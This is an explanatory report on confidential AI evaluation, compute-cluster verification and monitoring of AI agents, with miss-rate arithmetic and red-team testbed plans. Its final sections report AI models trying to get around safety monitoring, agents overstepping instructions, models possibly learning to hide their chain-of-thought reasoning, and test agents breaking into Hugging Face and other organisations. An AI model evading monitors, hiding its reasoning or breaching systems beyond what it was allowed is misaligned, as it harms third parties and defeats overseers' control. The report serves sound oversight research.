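Under AITE, companies and agencies both give their confidential information to NIST. Companies that don't want to do this, and agencies that aren't allowed to, have other options, which differ in what each side reveals and whom it has to trust.

| Arrangement | What each side reveals | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model goes to the data | The developer hands over its weights | The developer trusts the evaluator's security |
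| The data go to the model | The evaluator sends its questions to the developer's computers | The evaluator trusts the developer not to keep or read them |
| Both enter a neutral enclave | Each side shows the other at least part of the code it wants to run | Both trust the chip, the service that checks it and their own reading of the code |
| Only agreed facts leave | The owner answers approved questions about its data or model | The person asking trusts that the owner's data are genuine and complete |

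Sending the model to the data suits a government with a secure building and data that may not leave it. If the grid model ran on the electricity company's own machines, the control-room records would stay where they were. But storing the weights in more places creates more opportunities to steal them.

An evaluator usually sends test questions to the model over the internet, much as a customer would, and receives the answers. Companies have promised in contracts not to log the questions, but an evaluator has no direct way to check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods neglect the evaluator's secrets in particular. That seems right for hidden tests, because a developer will probably find out eventually if its weights leak, but an evaluator whose questions leak may never learn why scores went up.

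An *enclave* is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts what is inside, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out how two parties can use one with PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code to run the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and the code to score the answers.
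2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives that party only one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its own software, so that both parties can check that it runs what they agreed on.
4. Each party uploads its secrets and its code, with some parts blacked out if necessary.
5. Each reviews the code and approves it. The test then runs, and the results go to whoever the parties have agreed may see them.

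Reviewing the code is essential because encryption would not stop the scoring code from copying the weights into the results file. The developer's code could leak the questions in the same way.

In 2024, OpenMined tested a secure enclave for AI evaluation with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless substitutes for a sensitive model and test data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run and approving it. They would probably need far longer for a sensitive model, with lawyers and security staff involved.

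In August 2026, AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the first trial with real secrets, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on unpublished questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) gives the same account from Google's side. Everyone who has described the pilot took part in it, so an independent attempt to break the protections would be more convincing than another successful run.

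The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip and the checking service having no flaws that Google could exploit. Without such flaws, Google should only be able to switch the enclave off. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that attackers found weaknesses in earlier enclaves, including side channels, which are clues such as timing that reveal something about the secret computation. Large models run on many chips, and the messages between those chips could create more side channels. In the 2024 trial, the evaluators could also see how the model was built, which a company would normally want to hide.

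Approving code in advance works better for a fixed list of questions than for red-teaming, because red-teamers change their attacks after every answer and would need either constant approvals or very broad permission. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on tests in which data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) links the work to future voluntary standards.

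Sometimes an outsider needs a particular fact but not the data behind it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes another use of PySyft, in which a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. The regulator in the grid example could find out this way how many of the company's operators followed harmful advice, without seeing any operator's records.

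Answers that are harmless separately can together reveal information about one person. Suppose the company reports that 9 of its 50 operators followed harmful advice. A week later, after one operator has left, it reports 8 of 49. Anyone who knows who left can now work out that this person followed the advice. To prevent this, the company can refuse to answer the second question or add a little random noise to each answer, a method known as differential privacy. More noise protects the operators better but makes the regulator's figures less accurate.

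### Classified tests and the national laboratories

Some test questions are too dangerous to use under any of these arrangements unless the whole test is classified. Staff who know how real weapons work can ask better questions about them, but only among cleared people, in buildings and on computers that the government has approved for classified work. The Energy Department has such computers, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

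The executive order of June 2026 put the NSA in charge of classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the renamed centre the lead on "unclassified evaluations". If a developer's engineers lack clearance, the NSA can tell them that their model failed a classified test, but perhaps little about how it failed.

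Bringing AI companies into nuclear laboratories creates risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary by Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that classified weapons systems sit on separate networks. It says much of the work with AI companies, however, happens in less restricted places, such as shared cloud tools and the computers where staff prepare data. A thief seeking only a company's trade secrets might also find information related to nuclear work there. American officials might mistake such a theft for spying on nuclear systems and respond more harshly.

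Wentz adds that each new partner gives attackers another way in, because a laboratory's strong security does little to protect copies of the data held by a partner with weaker security. Hackers linked to China have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take sensitive data from other targets. Wentz recommends strict identity checks for a proposed national science cloud and wants the most sensitive data to stay inside the laboratories. The risk of theft through a partner is plausible, but he describes no case in which a joint AI project led to one. Partnerships also allow companies' models to be tested on the laboratories' powerful computers, which were built for national security work.

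Classification also tends to spread from test questions to results. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new order, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. The halt seems to have been incomplete, since the centre's page later listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. A government can have good reasons to publish the weaknesses of a foreign model and withhold those of American ones, but readers then get a lopsided picture.

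Outsiders have also had trouble learning how the government's voluntary testing framework works. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for documents about it and received 132 pages in September. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

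### Checking a test that nobody may see

Keeping test questions secret helps keep them out of models' training data, but it also hides faults in the questions. OpenAI could find the function name that the problem didn't mention because it could read both the problem and the tests. After that audit, it recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that benchmark's 731 public problems. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of them are broken and withdraws its recommendation. Some of the tests were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass.

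Three experts screened every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but dozens of faulty ones got through. Government testers may write better questions, but this record gives little reason to assume so. If a hidden government test has similar faults, a developer may see only an unexpectedly low score, and the public may see nothing.

Scores also gradually reveal the hidden answers. In many online contests, entrants submit a list of answers and receive a score. If a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and allows unlimited attempts, an entrant can change one answer at a time, see whether the score rises or falls, and learn every answer in 101 attempts without reading a question.

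At AITE, developers submit a model instead of a list of answers, which makes this trick much harder. They could still submit many versions and keep the best. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each with a true score of 60 per cent, and the hidden test has 500 questions. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 2.2 points. If the versions make their mistakes on different questions, the best of the 20 will score about 64 per cent on average, and the developer can advertise that score even though four points of it are due to chance. With only three attempts, the average gain is just under two points.

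Evaluators can therefore limit submissions, and they can publish every score instead of only the best. At AITE, NIST posts the results of all submitted systems with the names of the organisations that submitted them. A developer that entered 20 versions would have all 20 results published under its name. The road map mentions a queue but no limit on repeat submissions.

Fresh questions help with both leaks and contamination. If a model scores 67 per cent on the old questions and 60 per cent on new ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen some of the old ones. But evaluators need many new questions to be sure. With 500 in each set, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 6 points, so a gap of 7 is only just large enough to suggest a real difference. Evaluators also have to show that the new questions are equally difficult, usually by trying both sets on people or models that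 cannot have seen either.

Once staff replace a question, they can publish the old one. Outsiders can then check it in full for faults, though only after it has been used, and staff can correct past scores if necessary. This would work for questions about line failures on a power grid, but not for questions about nerve agents, which stay dangerous after staff remove them from the test.

At AITE, NIST currently publishes its test methods and withholds the test items. Anyone can read the test plans, the number of trials and how NIST calculates the scores. A reader might object, for instance, that three still frames are a poor substitute for a video. But publishing the methods would not have exposed most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, because those faults were in individual questions.

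An *outside audit* is the only remaining option for questions that must stay secret permanently. Independent experts with the right clearance read a sample of the test and publish their judgement without the questions. The auditors should choose the sample at random. If they find no faults in 60 questions, they can be 95 per cent confident, by the earlier 3/*n* rule, that fewer than about 5 per cent of the test's questions are faulty. The work is expensive, since OpenAI needed six engineers for each problem. The agency that wrote the test must also agree to let the auditors in and to let them publish an unfavourable judgement.

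## How trials test ways to verify what AI computing clusters do

Under an agreement that let AI developers keep selling their existing models but temporarily barred them from training stronger ones, a company might have to prove that "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists almost the same sentence among the claims that verification tools could support. Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, builds some of those tools.

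In *training*, a cluster runs a model on a very large number of examples and adjusts the model's weights. In *inference*, the cluster runs the finished model to answer requests, and the weights stay fixed. An inspector has to find out whether a cluster has stopped training without seeing the model or the users' requests.

The claim that a cluster runs "only inference" needs more precise wording before anyone can test it. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, a model attempts many problems, and developers use the scores to adjust its weights. The attempts are inference, so if one cluster produces them and a second cluster elsewhere adjusts the weights, the first has run "only inference" while helping to train a model. Whoever writes the working requirement has to decide whether that counts as a violation.

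*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. The working paper, led by researchers at the think tank RAND, draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews but has not been formally peer reviewed. The verifier has to establish that (1) the declared work happened as declared, (2) it had the required properties, which here means that it was inference, (3) it accounts for everything the known data centres did, and (4) the owner has no secret data centres. A claim about one cluster involves only the first three tasks. The third is easy to forget, but an accurate record of 95 per cent of a cluster's work is little use if the training happened in the other 5 per cent.

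### Evidence from the chips, cables and power supply

Some AI chips can already sign a report on the software they are running, a process called *attestation*. The enclaves in the double-blind tests relied on it. For the inference claim, every chip would attest that it had started approved software and loaded a particular model. This could become the most exact evidence because it comes from inside the chip.

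Relying on signed reports from the chips themselves also requires the most trust. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, explains that a verifier has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the way they manage the secret keys. Someone who stole the right key could sign false reports. The owner also keeps the chips in its own building, where it could tamper with them, and current designs offer limited protection against skilled physical tampering. These designs are usually impractical for running the very largest models. Each chip reports only on itself, so reports from a thousand chips don't rule out another two hundred that report nothing.

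A *network tap* is a device that copies the data passing along a cable. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data, so the traffic between them is useful evidence, but it also contains a lot of secret information. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes placing a second device behind the tap to turn the traffic into a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the data. Anyone who later has the original data can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can realistically find different data that also matches.

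Amodo has to choose whether to fingerprint whole packets or only their contents, without addresses and other labels. If the fingerprint covers details that change from run to run, an honest repeat of the same job won't match. But if it leaves out too much, a cheat could hide messages in the unrecorded part.

Much of the hardware for network taps is already on sale. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that companies sell large numbers of devices that split the light in optical cables, and that stock-trading networks use programmable chips that can read and time-stamp traffic at 800 gigabits per second. He is less sure whether splitters will work on the links between AI chips, and how much secret work an owner could still do depending on where the taps are placed.

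A complete set of fingerprints would still not settle the claim, because someone else has to work out whether the recorded jobs were allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording all of a cluster's traffic in this way, treats the fingerprints as raw evidence. The method is also not meant to find computers that the owner never declared.

Power meters are much simpler. Training usually draws more power than inference because it keeps the chips busier, and its power draw swings widely as thousands of chips work in step. Inference tends to draw power more evenly. IFP cites early evidence that telling training from inference may be trivial if the owner isn't trying to hide anything. A deceptive owner could make training look like inference or tamper with the meter. Nobody knows how well meters would detect such deception, though disguising training would probably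 be costly.

A meter outside the chip doesn't rely on data from the chip, which is an advantage against an owner with a government's resources. Its crude readings also reveal little about the model. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier use them mainly to estimate the cluster's total computing from its power draw and compare this with the declared jobs. This requires knowing how much computing a given job should get out of a given amount of power, which they list as an open problem.

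The most direct check is *recomputation*, in which a trusted machine repeats some of the work using the recorded inputs and the declared model, then compares the outputs. For example, a company might declare that some chips spent an hour answering customers. If the repeat gives the same answers and takes about an hour, the chips had little time to do anything else.

Two runs of the same job may give different results even when nobody cheats. Chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly, which occasionally changes a word in the answer. Checkers who tolerate no differences will therefore fail honest companies, but tolerating small ones may let a cheat hide something within the tolerance. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem. Amodo is building a pilot that combines recomputation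 with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

Cryptographic proofs could one day replace the repeat run. They can show, without revealing anything confidential, that a particular model produced a particular answer, but producing the proof has taken many orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. Researchers are making proofs faster, partly with the help of prizes. The ZPrize contests paid out over $4 million for faster methods, and IFP reports that average gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times.

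Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, joins several of these methods into one design. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies dangers from advanced AI, and calls the paper a draft for others to criticise. The system would work like this:

1. Network taps fingerprint the traffic. The verifier receives only the signed fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data.
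2. Later, the verifier picks some of the fingerprints at random.
3. The owner puts the matching data into a sealed set of computers with no outside connection. These check that the data fit the fingerprints, repeat the work and test it against the rules.
4. The verifier receives an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, and nothing else.

The owner has to hand over the fingerprints before learning which ones the verifier will pick. This order matters because the owner would then have to change a record after the verifier already had its fingerprint, whereas the host in Chen and colleagues' example could move the warhead before a visit.

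Cankaya wants the system to work with existing AI chips, take weeks or months to install and add less than 10 per cent to the cost of the hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. He assumes each side would attack the other with the best hackers in the world, so his design doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. Guards and cameras would watch who touched the machines, since he doubts seals alone can reveal every kind of tampering. He also thinks a claim like "only inference" is not specific enough for a serious agreement, because an owner could run only inference and still use an approved model for something forbidden.

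### How many jobs to check

Repeating all of a cluster's work would take about as much computing as the cluster itself, so verifiers would check a sample. Suppose a share *f* of the recorded work is false, meaning that it was really training. A randomly chosen item is false with probability *f*, and a check of a false item exposes it with probability *d*. One check therefore succeeds with probability *fd* and fails with probability 1 − *fd*. The chance that *n* independent checks all fail is (1 − *fd*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one false item is

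1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*

With *f* = 1 per cent, *d* = 0.9 and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.991^300, or about 93 per cent. As long as the record is much larger than the sample, its size makes no difference. Three hundred checks work as well on a billion items as on a million, so sampling could take little work even for a huge cluster.

The false share matters a great deal, as these results for *d* = 0.9 show:

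| Share of work that is false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 24% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 24% | 93% |

A verifier can also spread its checks over time. If an owner falsifies 0.1 per cent of the work and the verifier makes 300 checks a month, the chance of catching the owner is 24 per cent in the first month but 96 per cent by the end of a year. Cankaya argues that this favours the verifier, because an owner who wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid detection every time. He also argues that owners won't cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what they would lose if caught, exceeds what they expect to gain. A 24 per cent chance might therefore be enough to deter some owners.

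The formula assumes that the owner can't predict or influence which items the verifier picks, and that all items are the same size. A secret training run might be recorded as one enormous job among a million small ones, and a random sample of 300 jobs would almost certainly miss it. Sampling random hours of chip time instead would solve this, because a large job uses many hours of chip time.

It also leaves out false alarms. If rounding or a faulty chip causes one in a thousand of an honest owner's items to fail to match, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of items a day, so even a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce one or more false accusations every day. Real cheats could also blame a malfunction. He wants trials to establish how often honest owners' equipment fails and why, and he wants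 both sides to agree in advance how they will investigate a mismatch.

The arithmetic covers only recorded work, so it cannot reveal a second, undeclared cluster. For this, Baker and colleagues rely more on people. They propose six layers of verification, three of them technical: features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But they expect owners could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology and could start sooner, though their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

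The formula also assumes that *d* applies independently at each check, which is harder to correct for. A method may have a blind spot and miss the same trick every time. Suppose experts are 90 per cent sure that their checks can expose a certain disguise, and that if they are wrong, every check will miss it. After 300 checks of an owner who falsifies 1 per cent of the work, the chance of catching the owner is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99^300), or about 86 per cent. More checks can never raise it above 90 per cent. To do better, the verifier has to find the blind spot, which requires people who try to cheat the checks.

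### The Lucid Computing testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out a plan to have such people attack a complete system on working machines. Lucid, a start-up, would install its tools on two servers at an unnamed government-funded European research institute. Each server has eight Nvidia H100 AI chips and would keep running the institute's ordinary jobs. The project is due to last 18 months.

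Lucid wants to verify three claims about servers: where they are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. It gives "only inference" as an example of a claim that someone could bring to the testbed. The first trials do not test that exact claim, though the claim about what the servers are used for comes closest to it.

In the first design, a small separate computer on each server starts before everything else. It checks the server's basic software, gives the server an identity that is hard to copy and signs the power readings. The chips attest to the software and the model. A programmable network card limits traffic and records measurements of it without keeping a full copy. Another device in the cluster then compares these signals with a signed list of the jobs the server was supposed to run, and issues a receipt. Each receipt is linked to the one before it, so removing one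 leaves a gap.

The device can, for example, flag a mismatch between the power readings and the job list even when the chips' reports look normal. The Nevada warhead team linked its door switches, cameras and item monitors for the same reason.

The institute's red team will try to replace the servers' built-in software, forge the chips' reports, falsify power readings, send data out by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. Lucid has set four targets:

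- the estimate of computing from power draw is within 10 per cent of the H100 benchmarks
- the system detects it when someone moves the chips without permission
- the system detects network traffic above the approved limits
- Lucid fixes every vulnerability rated high or critical that the tests reveal

Only the first target has a measured quantity and a numerical threshold, and it suits a small cluster better than a large one. A 10 per cent error equals the work of about one and a half chips in a cluster of 16, but 10,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Random errors would partly cancel out over so many chips, but a consistent error would not. Baker and colleagues are worried about projects that use thousands of chips for months. The targets for movement and traffic don't specify how often or how quickly the system has to detect a violation. A single success would meet them as written, but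 would be weak evidence that the system would succeed again.

Lucid says that the system is not good enough for a treaty. It also says that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. The hardest part of scaling would be installing so many monitoring devices and making sure each was installed correctly. The system can't detect undeclared computers, and it limits and measures side channels but doesn't eliminate them.

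All of this is still a plan. In an undated description, Lucid writes of "kickstarting" the project and asks readers which claims it should test, while its partner Amodo describes the testbed as already operating. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no published results. According to Lucid, Amodo's survey of the field found that attacks on recomputation systems had not started and that work on the security of the installations was behind schedule.

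### Why the builder should not run the attack

Builders who choose the attacks on their own system, as the Nevada laboratories did, tend to pick ones they thought of during design and have already guarded against. They also have a reason to hope the attacks fail, because they may lose a contract if one succeeds. At Lucid's testbed, the institute therefore writes the test plan and Lucid doesn't see it in advance. If Lucid did, it could strengthen the system against the planned attacks and leave other weaknesses unfixed, much as a developer can train a model on leaked test questions.

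Lucid and the institute are also supposed to agree on publication rules before the tests begin, and to publish the results even if they are bad. Otherwise a company could announce its successes and call the failures preliminary work. Until Lucid names the institute, outsiders can't judge how independent or skilled the red team is. The institute has an interest in a project it has agreed to host. But it also runs the cluster, and under a real agreement the cluster's owner would be the one with the chance to cheat.

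The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, makes a similar separation in a different field. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, is for security software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The call doesn't cover claims about computing clusters, although the software could protect the systems that run AI models.

ARIA planned to pay three to six *blue teams* about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build the software. A single red team would get £2 million to £3 million to attack all of it. Organisations may apply for both roles but can't hold both. ARIA pays the attackers directly, under a service contract, so they don't depend on a builder for their next job.

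The work runs in eight-week cycles, which were due to run from September 2026 to November 2027. Blue teams spend six weeks building their software and proving it correct, and the red team attacks it in the seventh. In the last week, the blue teams study the red team's report and choose their next target with ARIA. The red team may still find flaws in software that has been proved correct, because the specification may have left something out or the proof may rest on an assumption that fails in real use.

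The red team may watch the builders throughout the six weeks. This doesn't breach the separation between the teams, because knowing the design helps the attackers without giving the builders any control over the attack. A real adversary could spend a long time studying a system before attacking it. Cankaya points out that a government could practise in secret on its own copy of a verification system and use only the attacks that had worked. Without access to the design, a red team could easily spend its time learning what such an adversary would already know.

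ARIA's schedule is still tight, because the red team has one week to test possibly five different systems. If it finds no faults in a system, the system may be secure or the team may have had too little time to find them. Lucid's longer project could allow more time for each attack, but a fault that takes months to find leaves less time to repair the system and test it again.

### The proposal for an AI Verification Consortium

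In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. IFP, which wrote its report partly in response, warns that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to send in many inspectors or shut data centres down. David (in Somerville) (2026) reached much the same view in December, in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. He is a blogger who says he is no expert, but he makes the useful point that with working tools, governments could let data centres run under an agreement that would otherwise close them.

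IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium that CAISI would lead with industry. It would decide which claims matter most and when the tools must be ready, give grants to technical teams, and organise shared hardware testbeds and the contest with mock agreements. Since good components may still not work together, the consortium would also have a pilot data centre built with verification throughout, probably over several attempts. Intelligence agencies would then try to fool its verification system. IFP admits that monitoring equipment can give attackers new ways in, so it wants a separate data centre for the strictest security.

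According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Such a cluster would cost more than CAISI's annual budget of $10 million, which IFP wants to raise to at least $84 million. IFP also hopes that AI and cloud companies will donate equipment. That would save public money, but the donors would include companies that the finished tools might have to monitor.

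People who can do this work may be even scarcer than chips. IFP writes that, "by some optimistic measures", barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. Milton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* puts the number of full-time engineers at about 15, though the two figures may count different things. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a small group of engineers. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on verification for international agreements on AI, which is less than ARIA's single call. He runs Amodo and acknowledges that he would benefit from more funding, but nobody seems to have published a much larger estimate.

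IFP wants the American government involved from the start, because it could bring rival companies together and tell engineers what a future agreement would have to verify. IFP concedes that foreign governments might then trust the tools less, and would ideally have them take part or at least watch, but it thinks the matter is too urgent to wait for them. Going ahead without them is reasonable for basic research on meters and taps but riskier for a finished system, because China could refuse to install American devices in its data centres even if they had done well in American trials. In the Joint Verification Experiment, by contrast, each government tried out its own equipment at the other's test site.

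By early December 2026, no government appeared to have acted on the proposal. NIST's AI Consortium, which has six task groups, predates the proposal and works on measuring and testing AI. The White House accord on outside auditors is also separate. Those auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*.

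Milton has called for UK AISI to set up a verification team. The team would begin by reviewing existing pilots, including Amodo's, and could try to disguise training as inference to see whether the tools detect it. He suggests using publicly supported data centres for larger trials, much as Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990.

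## Monitoring AI agents in the test facility and after release

Suppose the electricity company lets the grid model send commands to power stations itself, instead of giving advice for operators to approve. The model is then an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps on its own. An agent can do damage faster than anyone can read its log, so the company wants a monitor that picks out harmful steps. Testbed staff can measure how often that monitor fails.

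### The parts of a monitor

A monitor needs a record of what the agent does, a rule for raising alarms, someone to review the alarms and a way to stop the agent.

For the grid agent, the record would include every command, the sensor readings behind it and any network connections. Cluster telemetry such as power draw would be far too coarse. Developers often also keep the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a problem, because models tend to state their plans openly there. If developers train the model on that text, it may lose its value as evidence because the model may learn to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some training runs accidentally included training on the chain of thought.

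The alarm rule can be fixed, such as "no command may overload a line", or it can be a *classifier*, here a second AI model that labels each step as harmful or harmless. Engineers can easily check a fixed rule, but it covers only the cases they thought of. A classifier can catch cases nobody listed, though its mistakes are harder to predict.

OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for its most severe alarms. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Without this rule, tired staff might let a doubtful run continue.

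The monitor may block one action before it runs, end the whole task or halt every agent of the same type. Anthropic's new classifier for its test environments blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a grid agent's task during a storm could cause a blackout, so the company would also have to rehearse handing control back to an operator.

### Measuring misses, false alarms and delay

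Testbed staff test a monitor by mixing known harmful actions with ordinary ones. They can write the harmful actions by hand, have a red team steer an agent into them, or use a model trained to misbehave. Anthropic made such a model by training it in 80 flawed environments where it could score well by cheating. Anthropic then ran it in simulations where another model imitated all the tools, so it could not damage anything real. The trained model attacked simulated outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring.

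Staff can then calculate two rates:

miss rate = harmful actions without an alarm ÷ all harmful actions

false alarm rate = harmless actions with an alarm ÷ all harmless actions

They also time the delay, preferably in parts, because a faster classifier shortens only the time from the action to the alarm. The other two parts run from the alarm to a decision, and from the decision until the agent has stopped.

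Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a monitor with published error rates. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of them, and the complete monitor only 0.4 per cent. But the later checks also dismissed some correct alarms. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6 per cent for the first stage to 17 per cent for the complete monitor. With only 52 cases, the complete monitor's true miss rate could be between about 8 and 30 per cent.

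An outside test of the same monitor had much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four routine maintenance jobs, such as restarting a service or deleting old files. The monitor missed 115 of 142 harmful actions (81 per cent) and wrongly flagged 22 of 111 harmless ones (20 per cent). An Anthropic model judged which actions were harmful, with some human checking.

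Both results could be accurate, because a miss rate depends on both the monitor and the harmful actions the testers choose. The outside testers varied how specific the instructions were, and people can reasonably disagree about whether "clean up the old files" permits deleting a particular file. A working requirement such as "misses at most 5 per cent" therefore has no clear meaning until staff specify the test conditions and define a harmful action.

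### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose the agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones will on average raise

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real alarms

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the monitor judges 99.9 per cent of actions correctly. In general, if a share *r* of actions is harmful and the monitor catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

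*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

When harmful actions are very rare (a tiny *r*), catching more of them (a higher *s*) does little to raise the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate *f* to a tenth of its value would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 9 per cent.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, these take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. A company whose agents take a million actions a day would need at least 21 reviewers on duty each day to find nine or ten real problems. It could raise the threshold for an alarm, but then the monitor would miss more. The second and third rows below are invented to show the exchange:

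| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Harmful actions missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 168 |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 2 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

The right row depends on how much harm a miss would do. The company could use a low threshold for commands that disconnect a power line and a high one for reading a file. It could also add a second automatic check, which works only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the second check dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real ones, reviewers would get about ten false alarms and eight or nine real ones.

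The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every real alarm, which is optimistic. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands Anthropic had planted, while the classifier caught 89 per cent. Anthropic cited the study when it replaced user approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result, and trained reviewers might do better. But Anthropic also found that its own specialist reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false.

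Confirming a very low false alarm rate also takes a large number of harmless actions. By the 3/*n* rule, staff need to observe 300,000 of them with no false alarms to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.001 per cent.

Some monitors raise few alarms. AI News reports that an OpenAI monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal programming sessions in about five months and sent about 1,000 to human reviewers, roughly seven a day. Many of the flagged sessions came from deliberate red-teaming. A few people could review that many, but the count doesn't include what the monitor missed. OpenAI had also concentrated such monitoring on programming work rather than on its research environments, where its most serious incident happened.

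### How test environments failed in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had breached three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate case at the institute in the same month. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI were all measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks.

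Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety group, studied the OpenAI case on the company's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment, though OpenAI could redact non-public information.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
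|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Tens of thousands of agents, about 700 of them in the attack | 141,006 runs reviewed, six of them in the three incidents | 122 runs, ten of them with unsanctioned actions |
| Internet access | Supposed to be blocked | Supposed to be blocked but open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Known effects | Agents entered Hugging Face's live systems and copied private code | Models entered real systems at three organisations, in one case reaching several hundred rows of data | 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, no known harm |
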